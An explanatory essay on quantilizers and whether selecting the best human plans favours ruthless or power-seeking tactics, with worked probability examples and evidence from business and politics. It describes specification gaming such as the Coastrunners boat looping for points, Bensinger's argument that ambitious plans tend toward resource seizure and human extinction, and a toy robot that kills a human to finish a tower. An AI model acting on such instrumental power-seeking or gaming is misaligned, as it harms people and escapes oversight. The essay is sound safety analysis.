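# Whether selecting the most successful human plans selects for ruthless and power-seeking tactics

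## Choosing from the best human plans

Quantilization is a proposed way of limiting how hard an artificial intelligence (AI) system pushes towards a goal. The system ranks the plans that people might make for a task by how well it predicts each would work, then picks one at random from the top few per cent, rather than searching for the best plan of any kind. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016).

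The proposed system picks the human plans most likely to succeed, and people sometimes succeed by threatening rivals, breaking rules or gathering control they did not need. If plans that involve such conduct tend to do better, selecting for success will favor them. That would undermine the proposal's assumption that a system limited to human plans should be tolerable because most human plans are. Whether such plans do better is mostly a question about human affairs, and much of the evidence comes from company founders, elections and careers.

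### Searching every possible plan

A program that searches for the highest score will use any method that achieves it, including methods its designers did not foresee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists several cases. One program learned to play Coastrunners, a boat-racing video game, and raised its score by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for walking speed grew large legs and then fell over. These cases are comic because they happened in small simulated worlds. Taylor's example, in the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, is a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

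MIRI's Rob Bensinger gives the most general form of this fear in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, software with the breadth of human intellect. His argument is about plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards some hard-to-reach state, regardless of who or what carries them out. Suppose someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. They know only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as building a fast-running whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to execute the plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone.

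Bensinger gives three reasons. First, a task that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to work if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats, almost regardless of its goal. People in the field call these "convergent instrumental strategies", where "instrumental" means that a planner takes a step because it helps reach the goal, not for its own sake. Third, humans are in the way, because their bodies, food, water and air are usable material and because they could build a rival AI with a different plan. None of this requires malice. Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless, but he holds that the vast majority are not.

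Nobody can test this argument by experiment, and one of its inferences is weak. Bensinger infers from the usefulness of seizing resources that most successful plans seize them. But extra steps make a plan longer, and if the weighting favours short plans, as it presumably does, a takeover must improve the chance of success enough to offset its extra length. Bensinger does not show that it does. His argument also depends on the goal being superhumanly ambitious. A plan to repaint a school requires no dangerous technology, so the argument cannot simply be extended to everyday tasks.

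Bensinger offers two explanations for why most people do not find ambitious plans frightening. The first is that nearly all the impressive plans people have encountered came from humans, who overlap hugely in their values, styles of thinking and abilities, so people are tempted to view every strong plan as if a human had made it. The second, which he gives in a footnote, is that real-life plans may seem safe because they are weak.

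How safe it is to choose the best human plans depends largely on why human plans are safe. If they are safe because humans made them, the best plans should be about as safe as the average ones, but if they are safe because they are weak, choosing the strongest removes some of that protection.

Researchers also disagree about how human an AI system's plans are. Bensinger expects current methods, even when trained on human text, to produce something closer to random plans than to the plans of a civilization of human geniuses, though he concedes that neither picture is a good approximation of machine learning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, takes a different view in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (presented for general readers in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He writes that models inherit "a vast range of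 humanlike motivations" from the human work on which they train (quoted in the online discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*). If he is right, the worry shifts from alien plans toward human ones, because human motives include ambition and spite.

### How a quantilizer works

Asking a system for less does not rule out extreme plans. The reference page *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system whose only task is to paint one car pink. If the system gets full marks for one pink car and nothing extra for a second, it can still go to extremes, because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with a 0.999 chance, and some further precaution is always available. If any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success will do, both the modest plan and the extreme one pass, and the system has no reason to prefer the modest one.

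Taylor's answer was to specify where the plans come from. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is the range of plans humans would make for a task, each with its probability. It also needs a fraction, q. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected success, keeps the top fraction q and picks among those at random, so that plans which people would choose more often keep their larger share of the draw. In symbols, let D(a) be the probability that a person would choose plan a. The quantilizer then chooses a with probability

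Q(a) = D(a) / q if a lies in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise,

apart from a small adjustment when a plan straddles the boundary. With q = 0.1, one can picture a thousand people who each write down a plan. The quantilizer keeps the best hundred and draws one out of a hat. As Carey points out, the two ends of the scale are familiar: at q = 1 the system just imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero it chooses the top-scoring plan among those that people might conceivably make.

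The ranking uses predicted success, which is how well a plan should do on average, judged beforehand. This differs from realized success, which is how well the plan turned out, including luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has high realized success but low predicted success.

Someone has to supply the base distribution. In one of Carey's experiments, the experimenter played a simple driving game by hand, and the 901 recorded runs represented the range of human behaviour. Written plans are harder to collect. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, proposes training a model on human writing and then asking it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. Each answer counts as one draw from the base distribution.

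The argument for starting from human plans was that people rarely do the things that make an unrestricted search frightening. MIRI described the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the score favours useful plans and the base distribution favours predictable ones. A system told to cure cancer might find that it can cut cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. Hardly any human would propose that, so a quantilizer will seldom choose it, however well it scores. The same reasoning applied to seizing control of the world's resources. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of intelligent agents, compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten one. The eater is fairly safe without inspecting any of them.

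A quantilizer ranks human plans by how well they are expected to achieve a goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If ruthlessness is unrelated to rank, the probability of picking a ruthless plan stays the same, but it rises if ruthless plans tend to rank higher. Taylor proved that this probability can grow by at most a factor of 1/q, which still allows a large increase when q is small.

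The reassurance also applies much better to bizarre plans, such as spreading a disease to improve cancer statistics, than to nasty ones. People often drive competitors out of business, so any accurate model of human planning has to include plans to do it.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses a related problem. Changing the request from a good person to a "good and extremely capable person" improves the plans but also raises the odds of a bad outcome. The essay's example is a biologist whose very beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. This danger comes from the biologist's ability and could arise even if the biologist were entirely ethical. Ruthlessness might follow a different pattern, since a very capable planner may need it less. The essay offers reasoning but no measurements, so it cannot settle whether more capable planners are more or less ruthless.

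### What counts as ruthless or power-seeking

A tactic is a kind of step that a plan may contain. Three kinds of tactic matter here, and each ranges from everyday acts to criminal or tyrannical ones.

| Kind of tactic | What the step does | Mild example | Severe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Harms or threatens others in order to get ahead | A shopkeeper runs advertisements that mock a competitor | A shopkeeper burns the competitor's shop down |
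| Rule-bending | Breaks a law, an agreement or an accepted norm in order to get ahead | A job applicant turns ten months of experience into a year | A company forges its accounts |
| Power-seeking | Gains resources, position or control beyond what the task itself needs | A manager asks for two more staff than the project requires | A president dismisses the judges who could overrule him |

"Ruthless" covers aggressive and rule-bending tactics. A single step can belong to several kinds at once: arson is both aggressive and illegal.

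Evidence about the tactics in the mild column is little help in judging those in the severe column, and vice versa. For example, finding that successful managers bargain hard doesn't show whether they commit arson. The share of plans that count as aggressive also depends on where a researcher sets the threshold. *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* gives the example of an assistant told to "Get me a great TV for a great price", which might manipulate people to do so, for instance by negotiating. Haggling over a television barely counts as aggressive. A researcher who includes it will find aggressive tactics in a large share of ordinary plans, while one who starts at blackmail will find them in almost none.

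Power-seeking is the hardest of the three to identify, because someone has to judge what a task needs. Raising money is not a sign of power-seeking in a plan whose purpose is to raise money. MIRI's *The Problem* says that what looks like power-seeking in one context would count as "good hustle" in another. It is describing the inner workings of AI systems, but the point applies just as well to a salesman who collects more contacts than he can call.

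Seeking power as a means also differs from seeking it as the goal. Stockfish, the leading chess program, captures pieces and narrows its opponent's options. MIRI notes that it captures pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them. People can seek power for either reason. One person joins a committee because it controls a permit she needs, and leaves once she has the permit. Another takes up a good cause to get onto committees. An observer may see both take the same steps for months.

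When power doesn't help with a task, a planner who wants it only as a means has no reason to seek it, but one who wants it for its own sake will work it into the plan anyway. If that planner is also competent, the plan may still rank near the top.

### A new hospital

Suppose that a town asks for a plan to raise the money for a new hospital. Among the many plans that people might propose are these:

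1. An honest appeal. The organisers publish the cost of the building and the number of patients who now travel elsewhere for treatment, and ask households and local firms to give.
2. An inflated appeal. The organisers run the same campaign but tell donors that a benefactor will match every gift that arrives this month. No such benefactor exists.
3. A pressure campaign. The organisers warn local firms that a list of those who refused to give will appear in the newspaper, and hint that customers will take note.
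4. A board takeover. The organisers get their allies onto the board of a rival charity, which raises money for a hospice, and redirect its donors and reserves to the hospital. Once the hospital is built they keep their seats.

The inflated appeal bends the rules and is illegal in many places. The pressure campaign is aggressive. The takeover is power-seeking because it leaves the organisers in control of an organisation long after the hospital has its money. It is also aggressive because the hospice loses out. A human fundraiser could plausibly suggest any of the four plans, unlike a plan to spread disease, so all four belong in the base distribution.

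Each type of plan can also be done well or badly. A gifted fundraiser's honest appeal may bring in more than a clumsy takeover that ends in court, so a ranking of a thousand proposals would mix the types together. We cannot tell from the list alone what the top hundred would contain.

The base rate of a tactic is the share of plans in the base distribution that use it. The success threshold is the score a plan must reach for the system to keep it. Suppose 40 of the thousand proposals invent a benefactor, a base rate of 4 per cent. If 4 of the top hundred do so, selecting for success has not changed the tactic's share. If 12 do, selection has tripled it. If only 1 does, selection has cut it by three quarters, and the town is safer with a quantilizer than with a proposal taken at random.

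For any task and tactic, we can ask whether the tactic's share of the plans that pass the threshold is higher than its base rate. If it is, we can ask how many times higher, and for which tasks.

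## How a success threshold changes the share of a tactic

If 12 of the 40 hospital proposals with an invented benefactor reach the top hundred, the tactic's share triples. The share rises because proposals with the tactic pass the threshold more often than those without it. Of the 40 with the tactic, 30 per cent pass, compared with 88 of the other 960, or about 9.2 per cent. The ratio of these two rates, about 3.3, is the tactic's likelihood ratio.

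Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the tactic's new share. It is simplest in odds, which compare the number of plans that use a tactic with the number that do not:

odds among the winners = odds in the base distribution × likelihood ratio

The hospital odds start at 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 12 to 88, which matches the count.

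The proof is short. Let b be the base rate, s₁ the fraction of plans with the tactic that pass, and s₀ the fraction of plans without it that pass. Then b × s₁ of all plans use the tactic and pass, while (1 − b) × s₀ pass without it. Dividing one by the other gives

[b / (1 − b)] × [s₁ / s₀]

which is the base odds times the likelihood ratio. Selection therefore concentrates a tactic only if the ratio is above 1. Below 1 it thins the tactic out, and at exactly 1 it leaves the share alone.

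The formula holds whatever causes the difference in pass rates. If gifted fundraisers are more likely to invent benefactors, the ratio will exceed 1 even though the invention raises no extra money, and a system that picks from the top hundred will still pick liars more often than one that picks from all fundraisers.

The effect of a given ratio also depends on how common the tactic was to begin with. A ratio of 3 raises a tactic's share from 1 per cent of all plans to about 2.9 per cent of winners, or from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. If no plan can pass without the tactic, the ratio is infinite and every winner uses it, however rare it was among all plans.

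### Raising the average and widening the spread

A tactic's likelihood ratio changes with the success threshold. In an invented example, ruthless plans make up 10 per cent of all plans, and the scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one ordinary plan in 44 then scores above 2, one in 740 above 3 and one in 31,600 above 4.

Ruthlessness might change the average score, the spread of scores, or both. Here is the share of ruthless plans, in per cent, among all the plans that pass each threshold:

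| Effect of ruthlessness on scores | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.3 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| Spread widens to 1.3 | 13 | 23 | 46 | 79 |
| Mean falls by 0.3, spread widens to 1.3 | 10 | 16 | 31 | 62 |
| Mean rises by 0.3, spread narrows to 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 3 | under 1 |

The 46 per cent figure comes from the case where ruthlessness widens the spread to 1.3 without changing the mean. A ruthless plan that scores 3 is then 3 / 1.3 = 2.31 spreads above the mean. About 1.05 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, against 0.135 per cent beyond 3 spreads, so the likelihood ratio is about 7.8. Multiplying the base odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 0.865 to 1, which is a share of 0.865 / 1.865, or 46 per cent.

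A higher mean raises the share of ruthless plans at every threshold, but slowly. Even at a threshold of 4, which only one plan in about 25,000 passes, their share has not quite tripled. A wider spread raises it much more at high thresholds, because it moves scores outward in proportion to their distance from the mean. A score of 4 is 3.7 spreads above the mean when the mean is raised by 0.3, but only 3.1 when the spread is widened to 1.3 instead. The bell curve falls so steeply there that a ruthless plan is nearly ten times as likely to pass with the wider spread as with the higher mean.

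When ruthlessness lowers the mean score of plans but widens the spread, a low success threshold reduces the share of ruthless plans and a high one increases it. Ruthless plans make up 10 per cent of all plans, but only 8 per cent of those that score above 0. Their share is back to 10 per cent at a threshold of 1, then climbs to 62 per cent at a threshold of 4. A researcher who found that ruthless plans do worse on average would therefore be wrong to infer that most of the best plans are not ruthless.

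A stricter threshold can also reduce a tactic's share. Bribing a clerk, for example, may reliably speed up a permit but never produce a great success. If a ruthless tactic raises the mean by 0.3 but narrows the spread to 0.8, plans that use it gain a little share under loose selection and almost vanish under strict selection.

If a quantilizer keeps the top tenth of plans, the ruthless share is 15 per cent when ruthlessness raises the mean and 16 per cent when it widens the spread, a difference few studies could detect. The share is 11 per cent in each of the other two cases. If the quantilizer keeps the top hundredth, the shares are 19, 31, 20 and 6 per cent, in the order of the table. The most alarming figures come from much stricter selection, which keeps one plan in several thousand. The values 0.3 and 1.3 are also invented, and a real tactic may change scores by more, by less or not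 at all.

### Why extreme success can point to variable methods

Organisation theorists reached the same result about spread when they asked whether firms should copy the most successful. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model that James March published in 1991, in which many firms compete for the top place in an industry. Each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance (the square of the spread). As the number of rivals grows, a high mean matters less. With very many rivals, the top performer is probably the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. Adding rivals has the same effect as raising the threshold, because the winner has to beat all of them.

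March's model also implies that firms with low average performance gain from taking large risks, because they have little chance of coming first by ordinary methods. If ruthless tactics are among those risks, these firms will be the most tempted to use them, and the few that succeed will appear among the winners.

Results also spread widely when early luck makes later success more likely. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) starts from the finding that noise and self-reinforcing success weaken the link between ability and performance. In its model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, an agent's results depend on merit and on how strongly early success leads to later success. Merit varies little between agents, while the strength of the reinforcement varies a lot. Where reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can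 grow into a large success, so the very highest results come mostly from strongly reinforced settings, and the agents with the highest expected merit are those just below the top.

Liu and Tsay support this with an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard singles chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act had reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, only between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single. This is stronger than ordinary regression to the mean, in which the biggest successes fall back but stay ahead of the rest.

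Denrell and Fang (2010) make the related claim in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a poor forecaster. For example, a forecaster who expects every new product to be a hit will correctly predict all the hits but be wrong about every other product.

None of these papers measured ruthlessness, so they support the arithmetic but don't show whether ruthless tactics widen the spread of outcomes. There is some reason to think many do, since an illegal scheme can bring a fortune or a prison sentence, and a threat may produce surrender or a feud. But the models concern realized success, whereas a quantilizer ranks plans by predicted success. For a quantilizer, the relevant spread is how much plans that use the tactic differ from one another in quality.

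### How the shape of luck changes the answer

The table assumes a normal distribution, in which very large deviations are extremely rare. In many competitions they are more common, which can change the results considerably. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each with a 50% chance of being skilled. A firm's performance was the sum of its skill, worth 1 or 0, and its luck, which was fixed when it entered. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth.

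The skilled share of surviving firms kept rising over time when luck followed a normal distribution. When luck came from a distribution with far more extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50 per cent, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

The reason is that a fixed advantage matters less as the required score rises. If luck alone can produce a score of 40, a bonus of 1 for skill makes little difference to who passes 40. Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share above an ever higher threshold returns to its base rate exactly when luck is "long-tailed". In a long-tailed distribution, a result known to exceed a very high mark will almost certainly exceed a slightly higher one too.

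The proof concerns skill, but the same algebra applies to any tactic that adds a fixed amount to a plan's score. Scores in the invented case could instead follow the Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed distribution from their simulation. If ruthlessness then moves the centre of the distribution up by 0.3, the ruthless share is about 12 per cent at a threshold of 1, 11 per cent at 2 and barely over 10 per cent at 40. If ruthlessness stretches the distribution by a factor of 1.3, the share levels off near 13 per cent as the threshold rises. With the bell curve, the same stretch gave 79 per cent at a threshold of 4.

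Selection can still favor ruthlessness where fortunes vary enormously. Much depends on whether a tactic adds to success or multiplies it. Suppose that fortunes are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution is long-tailed, so a tactic that adds a fixed sum to its users' fortunes would be hardly more common among billionaires than in the whole population. A tactic that multiplies those fortunes by 1.35 raises their natural logarithms by 0.3, so the top row of the table applies again and the tactic's share grows with the threshold. Squeezing suppliers a little harder every year looks more like multiplying a fortune than adding a fixed sum to it.

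In a second version of the simulation, firms drew new luck in every period, and the skilled share kept rising under both distributions. Each period was a separate test of moderate difficulty, so a firm could not pass them all through one lucky draw, as it might pass a single hard test.

Requiring repeated success works against erratic tactics. In the bell-curve example, the ruthless tactic lowers the mean by 0.3 and widens the spread to 1.3. If all the variation is luck, drawn afresh at each attempt, about 3 per cent of ordinary plans score above 0 five times running, and about 2 per cent score above 2 on a single attempt. The two requirements are about equally hard for ordinary plans, but ruthless plans are 4 per cent of those that meet the first and 16 per cent of those that meet the second. A career that a single disgrace would end is more like the five easy tests than the one hard test.

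### The most that a quantilizer can concentrate a tactic

For some tactics it is possible to cap the damage without knowing the likelihood ratio at all. If only 40 of the thousand hospital proposals invent a benefactor, the top hundred can contain at most those 40, even if every one of them passes. In general, the share of a tactic among the winners is b × s₁ / q, where q is the fraction of all plans that pass. Since s₁ cannot exceed 1, Taylor's limit on the growth of a tactic follows:

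share after selection ≤ b / q

With q = 1 per cent, a tactic used in one plan in a million can appear in at most one in 10,000 of the winning plans. For a tactic used in 5 per cent of plans, the same formula gives 500 per cent, so it sets no limit. For example, if a town keeps ten of a thousand sorted proposals, all ten could use a tactic that only fifty of the thousand contained.

So the limit is useful only for tactics rarer than q, and even then it is a worst case. In the invented example, 10 per cent of plans were ruthless. For a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth, the limit on their share is therefore 100 per cent, whereas the bell-curve calculation gave 11 to 16 per cent. For common tactics, we have to estimate how much better plans that use them score than plans that don't.

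This is why the reassurance applies more to bizarre plans than to nasty ones. For some tasks, a severe tactic can even be common. If the task is to keep a dictator in office, many plans in the base distribution presumably involve imprisonment.

Taylor's own result covers the size of harms as well as their frequency. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent of plans has at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times. Picking from the top fraction q makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so average harm can grow by at most that factor. This holds even for harms that the designers did not foresee and left out of the score.

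Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same guarantee. Suppose designers know only that the hidden harm from people's plans is tolerable on average. To guarantee no more than 100 times that harm, a system must never make any plan more than 100 times as likely as people do. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent achieves the most success within this limit. It makes the most successful plan 100 times as likely as people do, then the next most successful, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

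The guarantee is weaker when a system makes many choices in a row, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. For example, a harmful scheme might need three moves in a row, each of which people make one time in a thousand, independently of the others. People would then complete the scheme one time in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans with q = 1 per cent can raise that chance to at most one in ten million. A quantilizer that chooses each move separately can raise the chance of each move to one in ten, and the chance of the whole scheme to one in a thousand.

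### A tower and a murderous shortcut

In a toy model from online discussion of AI safety, called the murderous shortcut, the limit appears not to hold at all. A robot must build a tower by placing a given number of bricks in a row while a clumsy human stands nearby. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability almost 1/2. With probability 10⁻²⁰ it kills the human and places a normal brick. The idea is that safety training has made murder extremely unlikely, and that training for capability then leaves only the plans in which the tower gets built.

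In the harmless version of the game, the robot can use either kind of brick. Murder then gives it one more way to complete a step and changes nothing afterwards. The tower would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks before a successful plan was more likely than not to include a murder.

In the dangerous version, the human knocks the tower over if the robot places a wobbly brick while he is alive. A plan without murder must therefore use a normal brick at every step, which has a 1/4 chance each time. After a murder, either kind of brick will do, so each remaining step has a 1/2 chance of success. For a 75-brick tower, killing the human at the first step multiplies the plan's probability by 4 × 10⁻²⁰, then doubles the chance of success at each of the other 74 steps. This makes it about 756 times as likely to produce a finished tower as building without murder. Murders at later steps add roughly as much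 again, so among the towers that get built, the odds of murder are about 1,500 to 1.

Each extra brick doubles those odds. They are about 1 to 22,000 at 50 bricks and exceed 1 to 1 at 65. To keep a 1,000-brick tower safe, training would have to reduce the chance of murder at each step to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no training could achieve or verify.

The limit of b / q still holds. The chance of building the 75-brick tower without murder is 4⁻⁷⁵, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Even when plans with murder are included, only about one plan in 10⁴² succeeds, so q is about 10⁻⁴². The base rate of murder over 75 steps, b, is 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which makes the limit about 7 × 10²³. Since a share cannot exceed 1, this limit is correct but rules nothing out.

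With q fixed at 1 per cent, a quantilizer would choose murder with a probability of at most 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but it would almost certainly return a plan that fails, because nearly all the plans in its top 1 per cent fail. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very low expected success. The designer can keep the guarantee by fixing q and accepting failure, but loses it by insisting on success and letting q shrink to whatever the task requires.

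The model's most doubtful assumption is that every step is independent. Real builders differ in skill, and one who has laid forty bricks soundly will probably lay the next one soundly too. If one builder in a million were careful enough to finish the tower honestly, the odds of murder among the finished towers would be less than one in a trillion. Murder's share grows explosively in the model because its base distribution makes honest success practically impossible.

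The same effect can occur with less extreme numbers. The murder helps a plan succeed because it makes every later step easier, and control over a permit office or a charity's board can do the same. Suppose that 10 per cent of plans begin by securing such an advantage, without added risk, and that it raises the chance of completing each later step from 90 per cent to 95 per cent. With 10 later steps, these plans make up 16 per cent of the successes. With 50, they make up 62 per cent, although about one in 80 of all plans still succeeds.

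## What records of winners can and cannot show

The likelihood ratios so far were invented. To measure a real one for a given task, a researcher needs four counts: plans that succeeded with the tactic, failed with it, succeeded without it, and failed without it. Most writing about success includes only one or two of these counts.

Suppose that 1,000 people start ventures and that 100 of them use ruthless tactics.

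| | Triumph | Get by | Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless ventures | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Ordinary ventures | 30 | 600 | 270 | 900 |

If only a triumph counts as success, the four counts are 10, 90, 30 and 870. Ruthless ventures triumph 10 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 3.3 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 3. Ruthless ventures are a tenth of all ventures but a quarter of the triumphs. They also collapse more than twice as often as ordinary ones.

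A list of the 40 triumphs is hard to interpret without knowing how many ruthless and ordinary ventures were attempted. Readers may conclude from the 10 ruthless founders that ruthlessness helps, or from the other 30 that it is unnecessary. If half of all ventures were ruthless, the same list would mean that ruthless ventures triumphed only a third as often as ordinary ones.

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, prove that a list of winners can be enough to tell whether people with a trait succeed more often. The list must be a representative sample of all winners, and the reader must know how common the trait is in the whole population. If the trait is more common among the winners, people who have it succeed more often. Here, ruthless ventures make up 25 per cent of the winners and 10 per cent of all ventures, which gives the likelihood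 ratio of 3 without a count of failures. These shares do not show that 70 ruthless ventures collapsed, which a founder choosing a method would want to know.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Judging whether college dropouts are common among successful founders requires knowing the dropout rate among all founders. Lifchits and colleagues note that a quick search finds that 57 per cent of American students have not finished after six years but only 33 per cent drop out entirely, and that the rate is 43 per cent at community colleges and 2 per cent at Harvard. None of these figures is specific to founders. The base rate of ruthlessness is even harder to find, because colleges don't track it as they track dropouts.

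Writers also choose winners to fit their story. In an experiment by Lifchits and colleagues, people bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company. Before betting, one group saw five successful companies listed with founders who had graduated, while another saw the same companies listed with co-founders who had dropped out. Both groups had acknowledged that the examples were one-sided, yet 87 per cent of the first group bet on the graduate, compared with 32 per cent of the second. A writer could probably choose examples in the same way to persuade readers that success takes ruthlessness or that it takes kindness.

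Researchers can make a fair comparison without tracing every failure. When successes are rare, they can study all of them alongside a random sample of the rest and correct for the sampling. A random 40 of the 960 ventures that did not triumph would include about four ruthless ones, compared with ten among the 40 that did.

### Failures that leave no record

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from successes without seeing the failures. A popular illustration is a picture of a wartime bomber with dots where bullets struck the planes that returned. Planes hit elsewhere did not come back, so the armour should go where there are no dots. *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* notes that the picture dates from 2016, and that the report people trace it to, by the statistician Abraham Wald, contains only mathematics.

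Denrell (2003) explains in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* how this bias can make a risky practice seem to improve performance even when the two are unrelated among all organisations. Observers see only the organisations that survived when many others failed, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones.

Suppose that, among the invented ventures, a triumph earns 10 million dollars, a venture that gets by earns 1 million and a collapse loses half a million. Ruthless and ordinary ventures then earn the same on average, 850,000 dollars. But if the collapsed ventures are missing from the records, the ruthless survivors average 4 million and the ordinary ones about 1.4 million. One in three ruthless survivors triumphed, compared with one in 21 ordinary survivors, so the apparent likelihood ratio is 7 instead of 3.

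Whether a quantilizer favors ruthless ventures also depends on the measure of success. If the only information about each venture were whether it was ruthless, ranking by expected earnings would favor neither kind, while ranking by the chance of a triumph would put every ruthless venture first.

Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that a founder would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since a founder has to raise a great deal of money before losing it. Silencing critics may also contribute to either success or failure, because it can save a good project or let a bad one grow.

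### Methods described after the result

Even a researcher who finds the failures has to establish what methods each venture used, and people describe methods differently once they know the result. This is an example of what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a general impression shapes judgements about particulars. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) applies the idea to business. In the late 1990s, observers praised the technology company Cisco for its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, they criticised it on all three counts, although Rosenzweig argues that the company had hardly changed.

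In an experiment that isolates the effect, the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups they had performed well and others they had performed badly, when in fact they had done about equally well. Members of the supposedly successful groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than the others did.

Adding a comparison group doesn't solve this problem. *Built to Last*, by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, matched 18 outstanding companies with 18 good ones, but much of its information came from press articles and interviews that looked back on events. Collins's later *Good to Great* drew on more than 6,000 articles. Rosenzweig argues that more material reduces random error but not bias, and that *Good to Great* documented only what people wrote and said about the companies.

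The halo probably hides some of the ruthless tactics that winners used. The same treatment of a supplier may look like resolve in a company that prospered and like bullying in one that failed. If writers excuse five of the ten ruthless triumphs in this way but none of the failures, the recorded likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4. Descriptions written before the outcome are safer, as are matters of public record, such as the turnover of top managers, which Rosenzweig considers largely free of the halo.

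### Offences that nobody found

Court and regulatory records are less open to the halo effect, but they cover only detected offences. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate how many go undetected. The Enron scandal of 2001 brought down the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, and its former clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, came under intense scrutiny. The three economists compared how often frauds that began before the scandal were later discovered at these companies and at others.

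Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was equally common in both groups. If so, only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The true proportion may be lower, since the extra scrutiny may not have exposed every fraud. They estimate that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Fraud here means alleged fraud, because companies settle these cases before a verdict.

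Because so much is hidden, any difference in how closely people watch winners and losers can distort the comparison. Some pressures make winners more likely to be exposed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), an earlier study by the same economists, found that the hope of a better reputation generally gives people little incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists in large cases. Large companies also attract lawsuits because they can pay more.

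Winners' frauds can also be harder to detect. Specialist lawyers search a company's financial reports after a sharp fall in its share price, so a fraud at a company whose price keeps rising escapes that check. Companies with money to spend on lobbying may also avoid detection for longer. Yu and Yu studied large American frauds detected between 1998 and 2004 and found that companies that lobbied the government evaded detection for 117 days longer than those that did not, and were 38 per cent less likely to be caught by regulators.

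Suppose that 10 per cent of winners and 10 per cent of losers commit fraud. If investigators catch half of the guilty winners and a quarter of the guilty losers, fraud will look twice as common among winners. If the detection rates are reversed, it will look half as common. A modest difference in conviction rates is therefore weak evidence of a difference in fraud unless winners and losers faced similar scrutiny.

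### Measures and samples that build in the answer

Some measures of success partly count the tactic itself. If a manager's success is measured by the number of people who report to her, asking for more staff than a project needs is by definition a way to succeed. If a president's success is measured by years in office, dismissing the judges who could remove him is almost a success in itself.

The circularity can be less obvious. Henderson and Gochenour (2012), in *War and Presidential Greatness*, found that the fraction of the American population that died in war during a presidency strongly predicted how highly historians ranked the president. This may be because crises give able presidents a chance to show their ability, or because historians admire wartime leadership as such. In the second case, the rankings partly measure whether there was a war, and they are poor evidence that war helps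 a president achieve anything else.

Whether a circular measure is a mistake depends on the task. Years in office is the right measure when someone has asked a system to keep a president in power, but it is of little use for working out how to pay for a hospital.

The choice of people to study can also predetermine the findings. Arnold Ludwig's *King of the Mountain* profiles every ruler of a recognised country in the twentieth century, over 1,900 people, according to the publisher's description on C-SPAN's page for the book. Comparing the cruel rulers with the mild ones might show which kind kept power longer, but not whether cruelty helps people gain power, because the defeated candidates and failed plotters are missing.

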